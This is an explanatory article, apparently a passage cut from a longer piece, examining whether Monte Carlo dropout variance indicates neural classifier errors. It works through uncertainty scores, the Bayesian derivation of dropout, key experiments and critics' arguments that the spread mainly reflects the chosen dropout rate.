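# Does the variance of Monte Carlo dropout reliably show when a neural classifier is wrong?

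## How dropout yields many answers from one classifier, and how their spread is scored

A neural classifier is a trained network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, to one of a fixed set of classes. It returns a class for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Anyone who relies on it for a diagnosis would therefore like a number that indicates when the class is probably wrong. Monte Carlo dropout is an easy way to get one. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with a different random set of the network's units switched off each time, and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty.

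*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gave the method its best-known justification by deriving it from approximate Bayesian inference. The method is still in use. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network that separates supernovae and other short-lived events from artefacts in telescope images. Researchers disagree about what the spread between runs means. Some think it measures what the network has not learned. Critics answer that it mostly reflects how much dropout the designer chose, or that a single ordinary run gives an equally good warning of errors.

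### One network, many sub-networks

The last layer of a classifier computes one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest value, and that value (here 0.67) is the softmax score. Softmax does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.67 are right 67% of the time, even though the score has the form of a probability.

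Dropout was introduced as a training technique, not as a way to measure uncertainty. Large networks tend to memorise chance patterns in their training data, and randomly disabling units during training counteracts this. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives the full procedure. For each training example, a new random draw decides which units stay and which have their output set to zero. The remaining network produces a prediction, and the training step adjusts only the weights used to make it. No unit can then depend on one particular other unit to correct its mistakes, so training favours features that help in many combinations. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, dropout cut the error rate of a plain network from 1.60% to 1.35%.

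The dropout rate is the probability of switching a unit off. Some papers, including the one by Srivastava and colleagues, give the probability of keeping a unit instead, so a value of 0.8 in those papers means a dropout rate of 0.2.

After training, standard practice turns dropout off. All units take part, and the software multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by the probability of keeping it, so that the next layer receives the same input on average as it did in training. (Scaling up the surviving outputs during training has the same effect.) One pass through this full network gives one set of class probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on instead:

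1. Take the trained network and change none of its weights.
2. Draw a random set of units to switch off, run the input through what is left, and record the class probabilities. This is one dropout pass.
3. Repeat with a fresh draw until there are $T$ passes.
4. Average the $T$ sets of probabilities and answer with the class whose average is highest.
5. Compute from the same $T$ sets a score for how far they disagree.

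The number of passes, $T$, varies widely. Gal and Ghahramani used 100 for a demonstration on digits and 1,000 to draw smooth curves in a regression problem, where they found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The amount of computation grows in proportion to $T$, but the passes can run in parallel.

Steps 1 to 4 were not new in 2016. Srivastava and colleagues had already averaged the predictions of randomly thinned networks on MNIST to check how good their one-pass shortcut was. They needed about 50 sampled networks to match the shortcut's error rate, and using more brought an improvement well within one standard deviation, so repeated passes barely improved accuracy in that test. Gal and Ghahramani added a reason to look at the variation around the average, which earlier users had discarded.

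Predictions vary between passes because each pass drops a random set of units. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, and its last hidden layer has three units that contribute +2, +1 and −1 to the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog". With all three units present, the difference is 2, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 switches off each unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the surviving outputs to compensate. A pass that drops only the first unit has a difference of 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 and gives "cat" a probability of 0.50. A pass that drops only the third has a difference of 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 and gives more than 0.99. If the three contributions were +3, +3 and +3, every pass with at least one surviving unit would give more than 0.99. The passes therefore disagree when the answer depends on a few units or the contributions have opposite signs, but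 agree when all the units favour the same class, even if that class is wrong.

### In what sense the passes are an ensemble

People often describe the $T$ passes as an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. This description has some merit, because a network with $n$ units that dropout can remove contains $2^n$ possible thinned networks. The 64 units in the last hidden layer of Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' telescope classifier alone allow about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) treats dropout as an ensemble method for this reason, and notes that the independently trained ensembles in its own comparison, with a few hundred networks at most, were tiny relative to dropout's.

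But the thinned networks are not independent. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) pointed out that almost every presentation of a training example uses a different network, and that all these networks share the same weights for the units they have in common. Most of the thinned networks are never trained themselves, and work because they use weights that were adjusted while training others. Dropout passes are therefore all variations on a single solution, whereas a deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that were trained separately from different random starts and can settle on quite different solutions.

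How much the answers can vary also depends on where the designer put the dropout. In their digit experiment, Gal and Ghahramani applied it only before the last fully connected layer. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, took a pretrained image network, replaced its last layer, and used dropout only on the part they retrained. In set-ups like these, every pass combines the same image features in a different way, so any information lost in the early layers is missing from all of them.

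### Four scores from the same passes

Write $p_{tk}$ for the probability of class $k$ in pass $t$. The predictive mean of class $k$ is the average over passes, and the spread, or predictive variance, is the average squared distance from it:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{tk}, \qquad v_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_{tk} - m_k)^2$$

With more than two classes there is one spread per class, and papers sum or average them. The other two scores use Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely (0.69 for two classes, with natural logarithms). Predictive entropy is the entropy of the predictive mean, $H(m)$. Mutual information subtracts from it the average entropy of the single passes:

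$$I = H(m) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

If every pass gives the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and $I$ is zero, even when those probabilities are close to uniform. Mutual information therefore measures disagreement between passes, as the spread does, while predictive entropy also includes the uncertainty within each pass.

The distinction matters because uncertainty has different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. Smith and Gal give the example of predicting coin flips, where the best possible prediction is 50/50 and a million more flips will not improve it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could remove it. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) notes that telling them apart is useful because collecting more data is futile where only aleatoric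 uncertainty is left. It also explains why a single set of probabilities cannot separate the two. A classifier may output the same 0.5 whether it trained on thousands of relevant images that people label inconsistently or on no relevant images at all. Expressing epistemic uncertainty requires a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and the $T$ passes supply something like one.

Papers commonly label the spread and the mutual information "epistemic" and the average entropy of the passes "aleatoric". These labels are accurate only to the extent that the thinned networks resemble the range of networks consistent with the training data, which the arithmetic does not establish. Much of the dispute is about how close that resemblance is.

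### Splitting the doubt on three inputs

With two classes, a short calculation splits doubt into the same two parts without any logarithms. Let $p$ be the probability of "cat" in a pass, $m$ its mean over the passes and $v$ its variance. The variance is the average of $p^2$ minus $m^2$, so the average of $p^2$ is $v + m^2$. Then

$$\text{average of } p(1-p) = m - (v + m^2) = m(1-m) - v$$

and, moving $v$ to the other side,

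$$m(1-m) = \text{average of } p(1-p) + v$$

The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $m$, so it represents the total uncertainty in the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within the individual passes, and the second is the disagreement between them. Sale and colleagues use the same split for any number of classes by treating each class as its own yes-or-no question and adding the results.

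Here are three made-up inputs with five passes each.

| Probability of "cat" in each pass | Mean $m$ | Total $m(1-m)$ | Average of $p(1-p)$ | Spread $v$ | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.00004 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

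The input with 0.5 in every pass has zero spread, even though half of all such answers will be wrong if the probabilities are calibrated. Flagging only inputs with a large spread would miss it. The input with scattered passes has the same mean and predictive entropy, so only the spread and the mutual information distinguish the two.

The identity also caps the spread at $m(1-m)$, because the average of $p(1-p)$ cannot be negative. The cap is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 and 0.0475 at a mean of 0.95, so the spread must be small when the average is confident.

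Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 in every pass for two photographs, one of a cat and one of an unusual dog. The mean, spread, predictive entropy and mutual information are the same for both, as is any other score computed from the passes, so none of them can distinguish the wrong answer from the right one. Even a well-calibrated network makes some errors like this, because one in twenty answers given at 0.95 should be wrong. The concern is a network that makes many more.

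*Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) tests dropout variance on a network that makes predictions for the nodes of protein-interaction maps. The study ranked the nodes by an uncertainty score and by their loss, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. The rank correlation was between 0.30 and 0.53 for dropout variance, depending on the network's depth, and between 0.84 and 0.89 for predictive entropy. The paper's explanation is that variance peaks where the predicted probability is near one half, while the highest losses come from nodes that the network classifies confidently but wrongly. This explanation is incomplete, because entropy also peaks at one half. Some of the gap may come from nodes that get a probability of one half on every dropout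 pass, since their loss is substantial and their entropy is at its maximum, but their variance is zero.

### How the spread relates to mutual information

Many users of Monte Carlo dropout report the spread simply because it is easy to compute. Smith and Gal called this practice somewhat ad hoc and then offered a reason why it works. Write the mutual information as a sum over classes:

$$I = \sum_{k}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_{tk}\log p_{tk} - m_k \log m_k\right)$$

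Close to $p = 1$, $\log p$ is approximately $p - 1$. Put that in for both logarithms, and the bracket becomes the average of $p_{tk}^2 - p_{tk}$, minus $m_k^2 - m_k$. The average of $p_{tk}$ is $m_k$, so the linear terms cancel. What remains is the average of $p_{tk}^2$ minus $m_k^2$, which is the spread:

$$I \approx \sum_{k} v_k$$

For the scattered input in the table, this gives 0.10 for each of the two classes, or 0.20 in total. The exact value is 0.22.

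The approximation is good for probabilities near 1 and poor for small ones. At $p = 0.05$ the logarithm is about −3.0, and $p - 1$ is −0.95. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around the predictive mean instead and get

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \frac{v_k}{m_k}$$

For two classes with a mean of 0.5, both formulas give $2v$. At a mean of 0.95, Smith and Gal's formula still gives $2v$, while Toure and Stephens's gives about $10.5v$, so theirs scores the same variance about five times higher when the average prediction is confident.

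Variance and mutual information can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose five dropout passes give one input probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.79, and another 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The variance is 0.0064 for the first input and 0.0080 for the second, so the second ranks as more uncertain. The mutual information is 0.051 for the first and 0.016 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

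Whether variance or mutual information gives the better order depends partly on what the score is for. Sale and colleagues favour variance. Among other properties, they want a measure of epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when all the passes shift up or down by the same amount, and variance does, unlike mutual information. Toure and Stephens respond that this is a defect near 0 and 1, because variance cannot exceed $m(1-m)$ and so stays close to zero for a rare class, however strongly the passes disagree. In medicine the rare class is often the dangerous one. Most of the time, though, the choice seems to matter little. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the rankings of test samples by standard deviation across dropout passes and by mutual information had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 to 0.98, so they put roughly 92 to 99% of all pairs in the same order.

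### What "reliable" could mean

Calling Monte Carlo dropout reliable can mean three things. The first is error detection, where the classifier's wrong predictions receive higher uncertainty than its right ones. The second is detection of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. For example, a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier should receive high uncertainty, since no digit is the right answer. The third is calibration, where stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

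Doing well at calibration, error detection or spotting unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee doing well at the other two. A classifier that is right on 70% of inputs and gives every answer a probability of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities cannot help find errors because they are all the same. Suppose another classifier, also right 70% of the time, gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. A threshold between those values would catch every error, even though the probabilities are badly calibrated. Errors can also occur on familiar inputs. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is familiar but easy to get wrong, so a score that picks out only strange images will miss it.

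Calibration is a property of the predictive mean and has its own measures. The spread is not a probability, so a spread of 0.10 has no observed frequency to match. Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs depends on how a score ranks the cases.

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs, such as blur or a new hospital's scanner, that leaves the set of classes the same. The classifier's answers can still be right or wrong, so all the claims about errors and probabilities can be tested again under shift.

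### Grading a ranking on ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, three of them wrong. The table lists all ten from largest spread to smallest. The last column gives the error rate among the predictions left after a user rejects every one above that row.

| Rank | Spread | Prediction | Share kept | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |
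| 2 | 0.080 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 3 | 0.070 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 4 | 0.050 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 5 | 0.040 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 6 | 0.030 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 7 | 0.020 | right | 40% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 8 | 0.010 | right | 30% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 9 | 0.005 | wrong | 20% | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| 10 | 0.001 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 (0%) |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right predictions make 21 pairs of one wrong and one right. The wrong prediction at rank 1 has a higher spread than all seven right ones, the one at rank 3 beats six of them, and the one at rank 9 beats one. So 14 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. An uninformative score gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

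AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The curve plots the share of wrong predictions flagged against the share of right predictions flagged, at each threshold on the score. Smith and Gal used this method to test whether uncertainty scores pick out adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. The calculation is the same for unfamiliar inputs, with "unfamiliar" and "familiar" replacing "wrong" and "right".

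The last two columns of the table give the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the predictions kept against the share kept. This is closer to how a clinic might use the score, sending the most doubtful cases to a doctor. A perfect ranking would bring the error rate to zero once the user had rejected three predictions, while random rejection would leave it at about 30% throughout. In the example, the error rate falls to 14% when the user keeps seven predictions, then climbs to 50% when two are left. It climbs because the passes nearly agreed on the wrong answer at rank 9, so stricter rejection removes right answers before that one.

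Unlike the risk–coverage curve, AUROC doesn't reflect how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a more accurate classifier produces the same ten spreads and makes only the mistake at rank 9. It orders 1 of 9 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.11, far worse than guessing. Yet at every level of coverage, its error rate is no higher than that of the classifier with an AUROC of 0.67.

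## The case that the spread shows what the network has not learned

The argument for Monte Carlo dropout begins with a weakness of the softmax score. Training produces one function from inputs to logits, and the softmax converts its values into probabilities everywhere, even where there was no training data. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class problem in which the training data occupy a short range of the horizontal axis. At a point far outside that range, the fitted function is large, so the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. But other functions also fit the training data, and their values diverge outside that range.

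Suppose five functions fit the data about equally well, and at the distant point their class 1 logits minus their class 2 logits are 25, 15, 10, −2 and −8. The average difference is 8, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.9997 for class 1. Applying the softmax to each function and then averaging gives 0.62. The 0.9997 estimate doesn't show that two of the five functions give class 2 the higher probability.

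*Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016), a doctoral thesis that extends Gal's work with Ghahramani, gives the example of a user who uploads a picture of a cat to a website that identifies dog breeds. Ideally, the site would give its answer with a warning that the picture is unlike anything it was trained on.

The sketch only illustrates the assumption that uncertainty about the function grows with distance from the data. The rest of the argument is meant to show that dropout provides this uncertainty.

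### A distribution over weights

Bayesian inference keeps every setting of the network's weights in play and gives each one a probability. It starts from a prior, $P(w)$, which expresses what weights $w$ are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(\text{data})}$$

To classify a new input, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior.

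In a toy case, a network has only two possible settings, A and B, which are equally plausible before training. A gives the observed training labels a probability of 0.02 and B gives them 0.01, so the posterior is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. On a new photograph, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. The Bayesian answer is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7, whereas training only for the best fit would keep A and report 0.9. More data would usually favour one setting more heavily, and the disagreement would then count for less, which is why disagreement under the posterior is a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty.

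With millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, chosen from a family that is easy to sample from. The best member of the family is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P) = \text{average under } q \text{ of } \log \frac{q(w)}{P(w \mid \text{data})}$$

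The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Substituting Bayes' theorem for the posterior splits it into parts that a computer can handle. For $N$ training inputs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(y_n \mid x_n, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}) + \log P(\text{data})$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over weights drawn from $q$. The last term is the same for every $q$, so minimisation can ignore it. The first term rewards weights that explain the labels, and the second penalises straying from the prior.

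### How this becomes the ordinary dropout loss

The 2016 paper derives dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a model with several stacked layers that each put a probability distribution directly on functions. The derivation in the thesis is shorter and treats the network's weights as the unknowns. Both derivations use the same choice of $q$.

Let $h_j$ be the output of unit $j$ and $m_j$ the list of its outgoing weights. Dropout multiplies $h_j$ by a random switch $z_j$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The contribution to the next layer is

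$$(z_j h_j)\, m_j = h_j\, (z_j m_j)$$

Switching off a unit therefore has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. The right-hand side is a network with random weights $w_j = z_j m_j$, whose distribution is $q$. Training can adjust $m_j$, while the designer fixes $p$. As in the 2016 paper, $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit; in the thesis, it is the probability of dropping one.

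The first term of the objective is an average over all possible masks, where a mask is one full set of switches. That average requires too much computation, so the derivation uses an estimate based on one random mask for each training example. Each estimate is noisy but unbiased, and the errors tend to cancel over many training steps. The estimate for example $n$ is $-\log P(y_n \mid x_n, \hat{w}_n)$, where $\hat{w}_n$ are the weights that the mask leaves. This is the usual classification loss on a randomly thinned network, which is what dropout training computes.

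The remaining term is the penalty for diverging from the prior. Let the prior on each weight be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the prior length-scale. A large $l$ favours small weights and smooth functions. The negative logarithm of this prior is $\tfrac{l^2}{2}\|w_j\|^2$ plus a constant. Under $q$, the weights $w_j$ equal $m_j$ with probability $p$ and are zero otherwise, so the average penalty is $\tfrac{p l^2}{2}\|m_j\|^2$. The divergence also contains the entropy of $q$, which for fixed $p$ is approximately independent of $m_j$.

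The word "approximately" is needed because a distribution made of two exact points has an infinite divergence from a continuous prior. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani therefore replace the points with extremely narrow Gaussians and use an approximation that holds for layers with many units. Gal later showed that a prior confined to a finite set of values, such as the numbers a computer can represent, gives the required penalty exactly.

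Dividing everything by $N$ produces

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log P(y_n \mid x_n, \hat{w}_n) \;+\; \frac{p\,l^2}{2N}\sum_j \|m_j\|^2$$

Ordinary dropout training minimises the same first term plus $\lambda \sum_j \|m_j\|^2$. This second term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and the designer chooses its strength $\lambda$. The two objectives coincide when $\lambda = pl^2/(2N)$.

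In regression, where the output is a number, the formula has one more constant. The precision $\tau$ is the inverse of the variance of the noise in the observations, and dividing the objective by $\tau$ recovers the ordinary squared-error loss. Matching the penalties then gives

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set $\tau$ to 1, because the softmax already describes the randomness of the label. The identity then becomes $l^2 = 2N\lambda/p$, which ties the prior to the weight decay and the amount of data. With 60,000 training examples, $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, $l^2$ is 120, so the implied prior gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the designer collects ten times as much data and doesn't change $\lambda$, the implied standard deviation falls to 0.03. To keep the prior fixed, the designer would have to divide $\lambda$ by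 ten. A designer who tunes weight decay for accuracy is also choosing a prior, probably without realizing it.

### Why the passes should disagree where data are missing

If the derivation holds, a network trained with dropout for other reasons already contains an approximate posterior over its weights. Each dropout pass draws one set of weights from that posterior. The mean of the predictions approximates the Bayesian prediction, and their spread approximates the disagreement among networks that are plausible given the data.

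The loss may explain this. It is averaged over thinned networks, so for the same mean probability it is higher when they disagree. Two passes that give the right label 0.5 and 0.9 have an average loss of 0.40, while two passes that both give it 0.7 have an average loss of 0.36. Training therefore pushes the thinned networks to agree on the training examples. It doesn't push them to agree on inputs far from the training set, although they may do so anyway because they share weights.

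One objection is that the designer sets the randomness in advance, so every switch has the same variance whatever the data look like. Gal answers that fixing the variance of the weights does not fix the variance of the prediction. Later layers can amplify or reduce the noise from earlier ones, so a fixed dropout rate can produce almost any spread at the output, as the three-unit network for cats and dogs showed on a small scale. The spread can therefore depend on what the network has learned, but critics of the derivation doubt that it does so in the way a posterior would.

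### A 1 that turns into a 7

In the 2016 paper, Gal and Ghahramani tested the idea on a classifier, using a single handwritten digit. They trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, on the MNIST digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last fully connected layer. They then rotated an image of a 1 step by step and ran each of the 12 resulting images through the network 100 times. The predicted classes were 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7.

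For each image, the paper plots the logits and softmax probabilities of the three leading classes across the passes. When the digit is upright, the logits for "1" lie well clear of the others, and the passes agree. As the digit turns, the logits of different classes begin to overlap. The spread is widest around the change of class, where the network classifies the image as a "5". A single pass can still give some class a probability close to 1 there, but the probabilities from different passes range from almost 0 to almost 1. The paper concludes that it would be unreasonable to accept the "5", and that the system should ask a person for the label.

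The experiment shows that dropout passes can disagree strongly on a wrong answer in a standard network not modified for the purpose. But it used only one digit, and estimating how often this happens requires a test set with many errors, like those in the later medical studies of referral. The paper also does not compare the spread with the softmax score of one ordinary pass on the same images, and that score may well have dropped at the same angles. If a rotated 1 is still a 1, the network misclassified seven images, two as 5s and five as 7s, but the paper singles out only the 5s as extremely uncertain. The 7s suggest that the spread would not catch every error, though a person might also read some of them as a 7.

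The paper proposes measuring such a scatter with entropy or the variation ratio. To compute the variation ratio, Gal samples one label from each pass's class probabilities and takes the share of labels that differ from the most common one. If 100 passes yield 40 fives, 35 ones and 25 sevens, the variation ratio is 0.60. With many passes, it approaches 1 minus the largest class probability in the predictive mean.

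The variation ratio, like predictive entropy, mixes uncertainty within each pass with disagreement between passes. Gal, the method's main advocate, recommends in his thesis using mutual information to separate the two and reserves plain variance for regression. The common practice of reporting the variance of a classifier's probabilities therefore departs somewhat from his advice.

### Doubt that grows with ReLU units and levels off with tanh

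The sketch of the softmax applies only if uncertainty increases away from the data, and that depends on the network's activation function. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its output can grow without limit, while a tanh unit's output levels off at −1 and 1.

Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and extrapolated beyond the end of the record. None captured the seasonal cycle. With dropout switched off at prediction time, the ReLU network made a high-confidence but implausible prediction far from the data. With Monte Carlo dropout, its average was still wrong, but its spread grew with distance from the data, which gave some warning. The tanh network's spread stayed bounded.

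The proposed explanation is that each type of unit corresponds to a different Gaussian process, with its own assumptions about how functions behave away from data. Gal found the same contrast on a noisy synthetic dataset of 5,000 points, where the type of unit mattered more than the method of randomising the weights. Uncertainty increased far from the data in ReLU networks but not in tanh or sigmoid networks, both with dropout and with three other randomisation methods.

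The Mauna Loa experiment also offers some evidence that the dropout rate alone does not determine the spread. Tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different spreads early in training, but almost indistinguishable ones once training had converged. However, the experiment compared only two similar rates on one small dataset, and Gal notes elsewhere in his thesis that lowering the rate in a network of fixed size reduces the uncertainty.

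All of this concerns regression and does not automatically carry over to classification. For example, three passes through a ReLU network might give logit differences that grow in proportion to distance from the data, with slopes of 2, 3 and 4. At distance 1, the probabilities of the leading class are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. At distance 10, the logit differences are 20, 30 and 40. Their standard deviation is ten times larger, yet all three probabilities are practically 1. The spread in the logits can therefore grow while the spread in the probabilities shrinks, unless some passes come to favour a different class.

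### Other limits the authors acknowledged

Gal and Ghahramani expect the predictive distribution to have many peaks, because each unit's outgoing weights have two possible values and the number of combinations multiplies with each unit. The mean and variance describe such a distribution only partly. If half the passes give 0.2 and half give 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09. The mean and variance are about the same if the passes are divided equally among 0.133, 0.5 and 0.867, even though a third of the passes then favor neither class.

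A second limit comes from the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the posterior gives two settings of the weights a probability of 0.5 each. A $q$ that puts all its probability on one of them has a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the posterior instead gives a setting zero probability and $q$ gives it 0.5, the divergence is infinite. Variational inference therefore tends to choose distributions that are too narrow and understate the uncertainty.

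The effect appeared when Gal and Ghahramani used a ReLU network to fill gaps in a record of solar irradiance. The network's uncertainty rose inside the gaps, but in their appendix they describe the model as overconfident there. In his thesis, Gal uses the same result to warn of the dangers of variational estimates, although he writes elsewhere in it that underestimation does not seem to be a real concern in practice. The regression benchmarks below partly support that second view, but they do not test classifiers.

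The appendix also states that the dropout model is not calibrated. The size of its uncertainty depends on the units, the prior and the scale of the data, so the same number can mean different things in different networks. For regression, the appendix suggests comparing each case's uncertainty with that of other cases from the same network, which makes the uncertainty a way to rank cases. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most cases fall between 0.2 and 2, but low if most fall between 10 and 15.

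### The appeal of a method that needs no retraining

Much of the method's attraction in 2016 was practical. Rival variational methods doubled the number of parameters for a network of the same size and took longer to train. Monte Carlo dropout worked on any network already trained with dropout.

Dropout also did well against methods built to capture uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani compared it with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation on ten regression datasets. Their main measure was the log-likelihood of the test data, which is higher for better predictions and penalises both confident errors and needless uncertainty. Dropout had the best average log-likelihood on all ten datasets. On Boston house prices, for instance, it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for the variational method.

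This is the strongest quantitative evidence in the paper, but it transfers poorly to a classifier's spread. Log-likelihood improves with accurate predictions as well as with good uncertainty estimates, and the regression variance includes a noise term, $1/\tau$, tuned on held-out data, which a classifier's spread lacks. Gal reports a later comparison by Bui and colleagues on the same benchmark, in which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower way of sampling from the posterior, did best on average.

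Using an existing network unchanged can limit what the spread covers. The full derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but image networks of the time mostly had it near the end. Gal treats the earlier layers of such a network as a fixed transformation of the data, followed by a small Bayesian network, so the spread covers uncertainty about the last layers only. Adding dropout after every convolution, the operation that extracts local image features, extends the spread to the earlier layers. But this requires training a new network, and Gal found that the usual shortcut of predicting with a single pass performed poorly in such networks, so even the basic prediction needed an average over many passes.

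## The case that the spread reflects the dropout rate rather than the evidence

Critics of the Bayesian reading think the dropout rate largely determines the spread. The designer picks this rate before training, usually for accuracy. A measure of what the network has not learned would shrink as evidence accumulated and widen where evidence was missing, and the critics argue that Monte Carlo dropout guarantees neither. Most of their proofs and experiments concern regression, where the network predicts a number and the spread is the variance of that number across passes. Only some of the criticism carries over to classifiers.

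### Training on the same data twice

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted uncertainty estimates for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent should explore less as it becomes surer of the best action. They prove that dropout takes no account of duplicated data. Suppose training minimises

$$\text{average over examples and masks of the loss} + R(w)$$

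where $R$ is a penalty on the weights, such as weight decay. Now copy every example once. The average runs over twice as many examples, but each value occurs twice, so it stays the same. $R$ stays the same too. The same weights are therefore still the best ones, and with the same dropout rate they produce the same distribution of predictions.

A posterior would change as more independent batches of data arrived, even if each batch were identical to the first. In the earlier toy case, settings A and B gave the training labels probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so A had a posterior probability of 2/3. With a second identical batch, the probabilities would become 0.0004 and 0.0001, and A's posterior would rise to 4/5. After ten identical batches, A's posterior would be above 0.999, but the dropout network would make the same predictions as after one.

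The lemma depends on holding weight decay fixed. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote to *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, under Gal and Ghahramani's formula, keeping the same prior means halving the weight decay $\lambda$ whenever the amount of data doubles. So the lemma is not quite a fair test of dropout as its defenders define it, though it probably describes how most people train. But correcting the weight decay does not help much, as a very simple network shows.

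### One layer and 500 weights

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct and extend an earlier calculation by Osband. Their network has no input and only has to learn the average of a list of numbers. It has $K$ weights, and its output is the sum of those that dropout keeps, without any rescaling. Write $p_d$ for the dropout rate and assume that training makes all the weights equal to $w$. Then the output has

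$$\text{mean} = wK(1-p_d), \qquad \text{variance} = w^2 K p_d(1-p_d)$$

If the numbers have average $\bar{y}$, the expected squared error is the variance of the output, plus the squared distance between its mean and $\bar{y}$, plus the variance of the numbers themselves. That last part does not depend on $w$, so it has no influence on training. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives the best weight:

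$$w = \frac{\bar{y}}{K(1-p_d) + p_d}$$

Putting this into the variance gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{K p_d (1-p_d)\,\bar{y}^2}{(K - Kp_d + p_d)^2}$$

The formula includes the dropout rate, the size of the network and the average of the data, but not the number of data points or how much they vary.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with 500 weights and two datasets, each containing 3,200 numbers with an average of 10. The standard deviation was 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. The last column of the table shows the variance that Bayesian inference with a flat prior would assign to the average, which is the variance of the data divided by 3,200.

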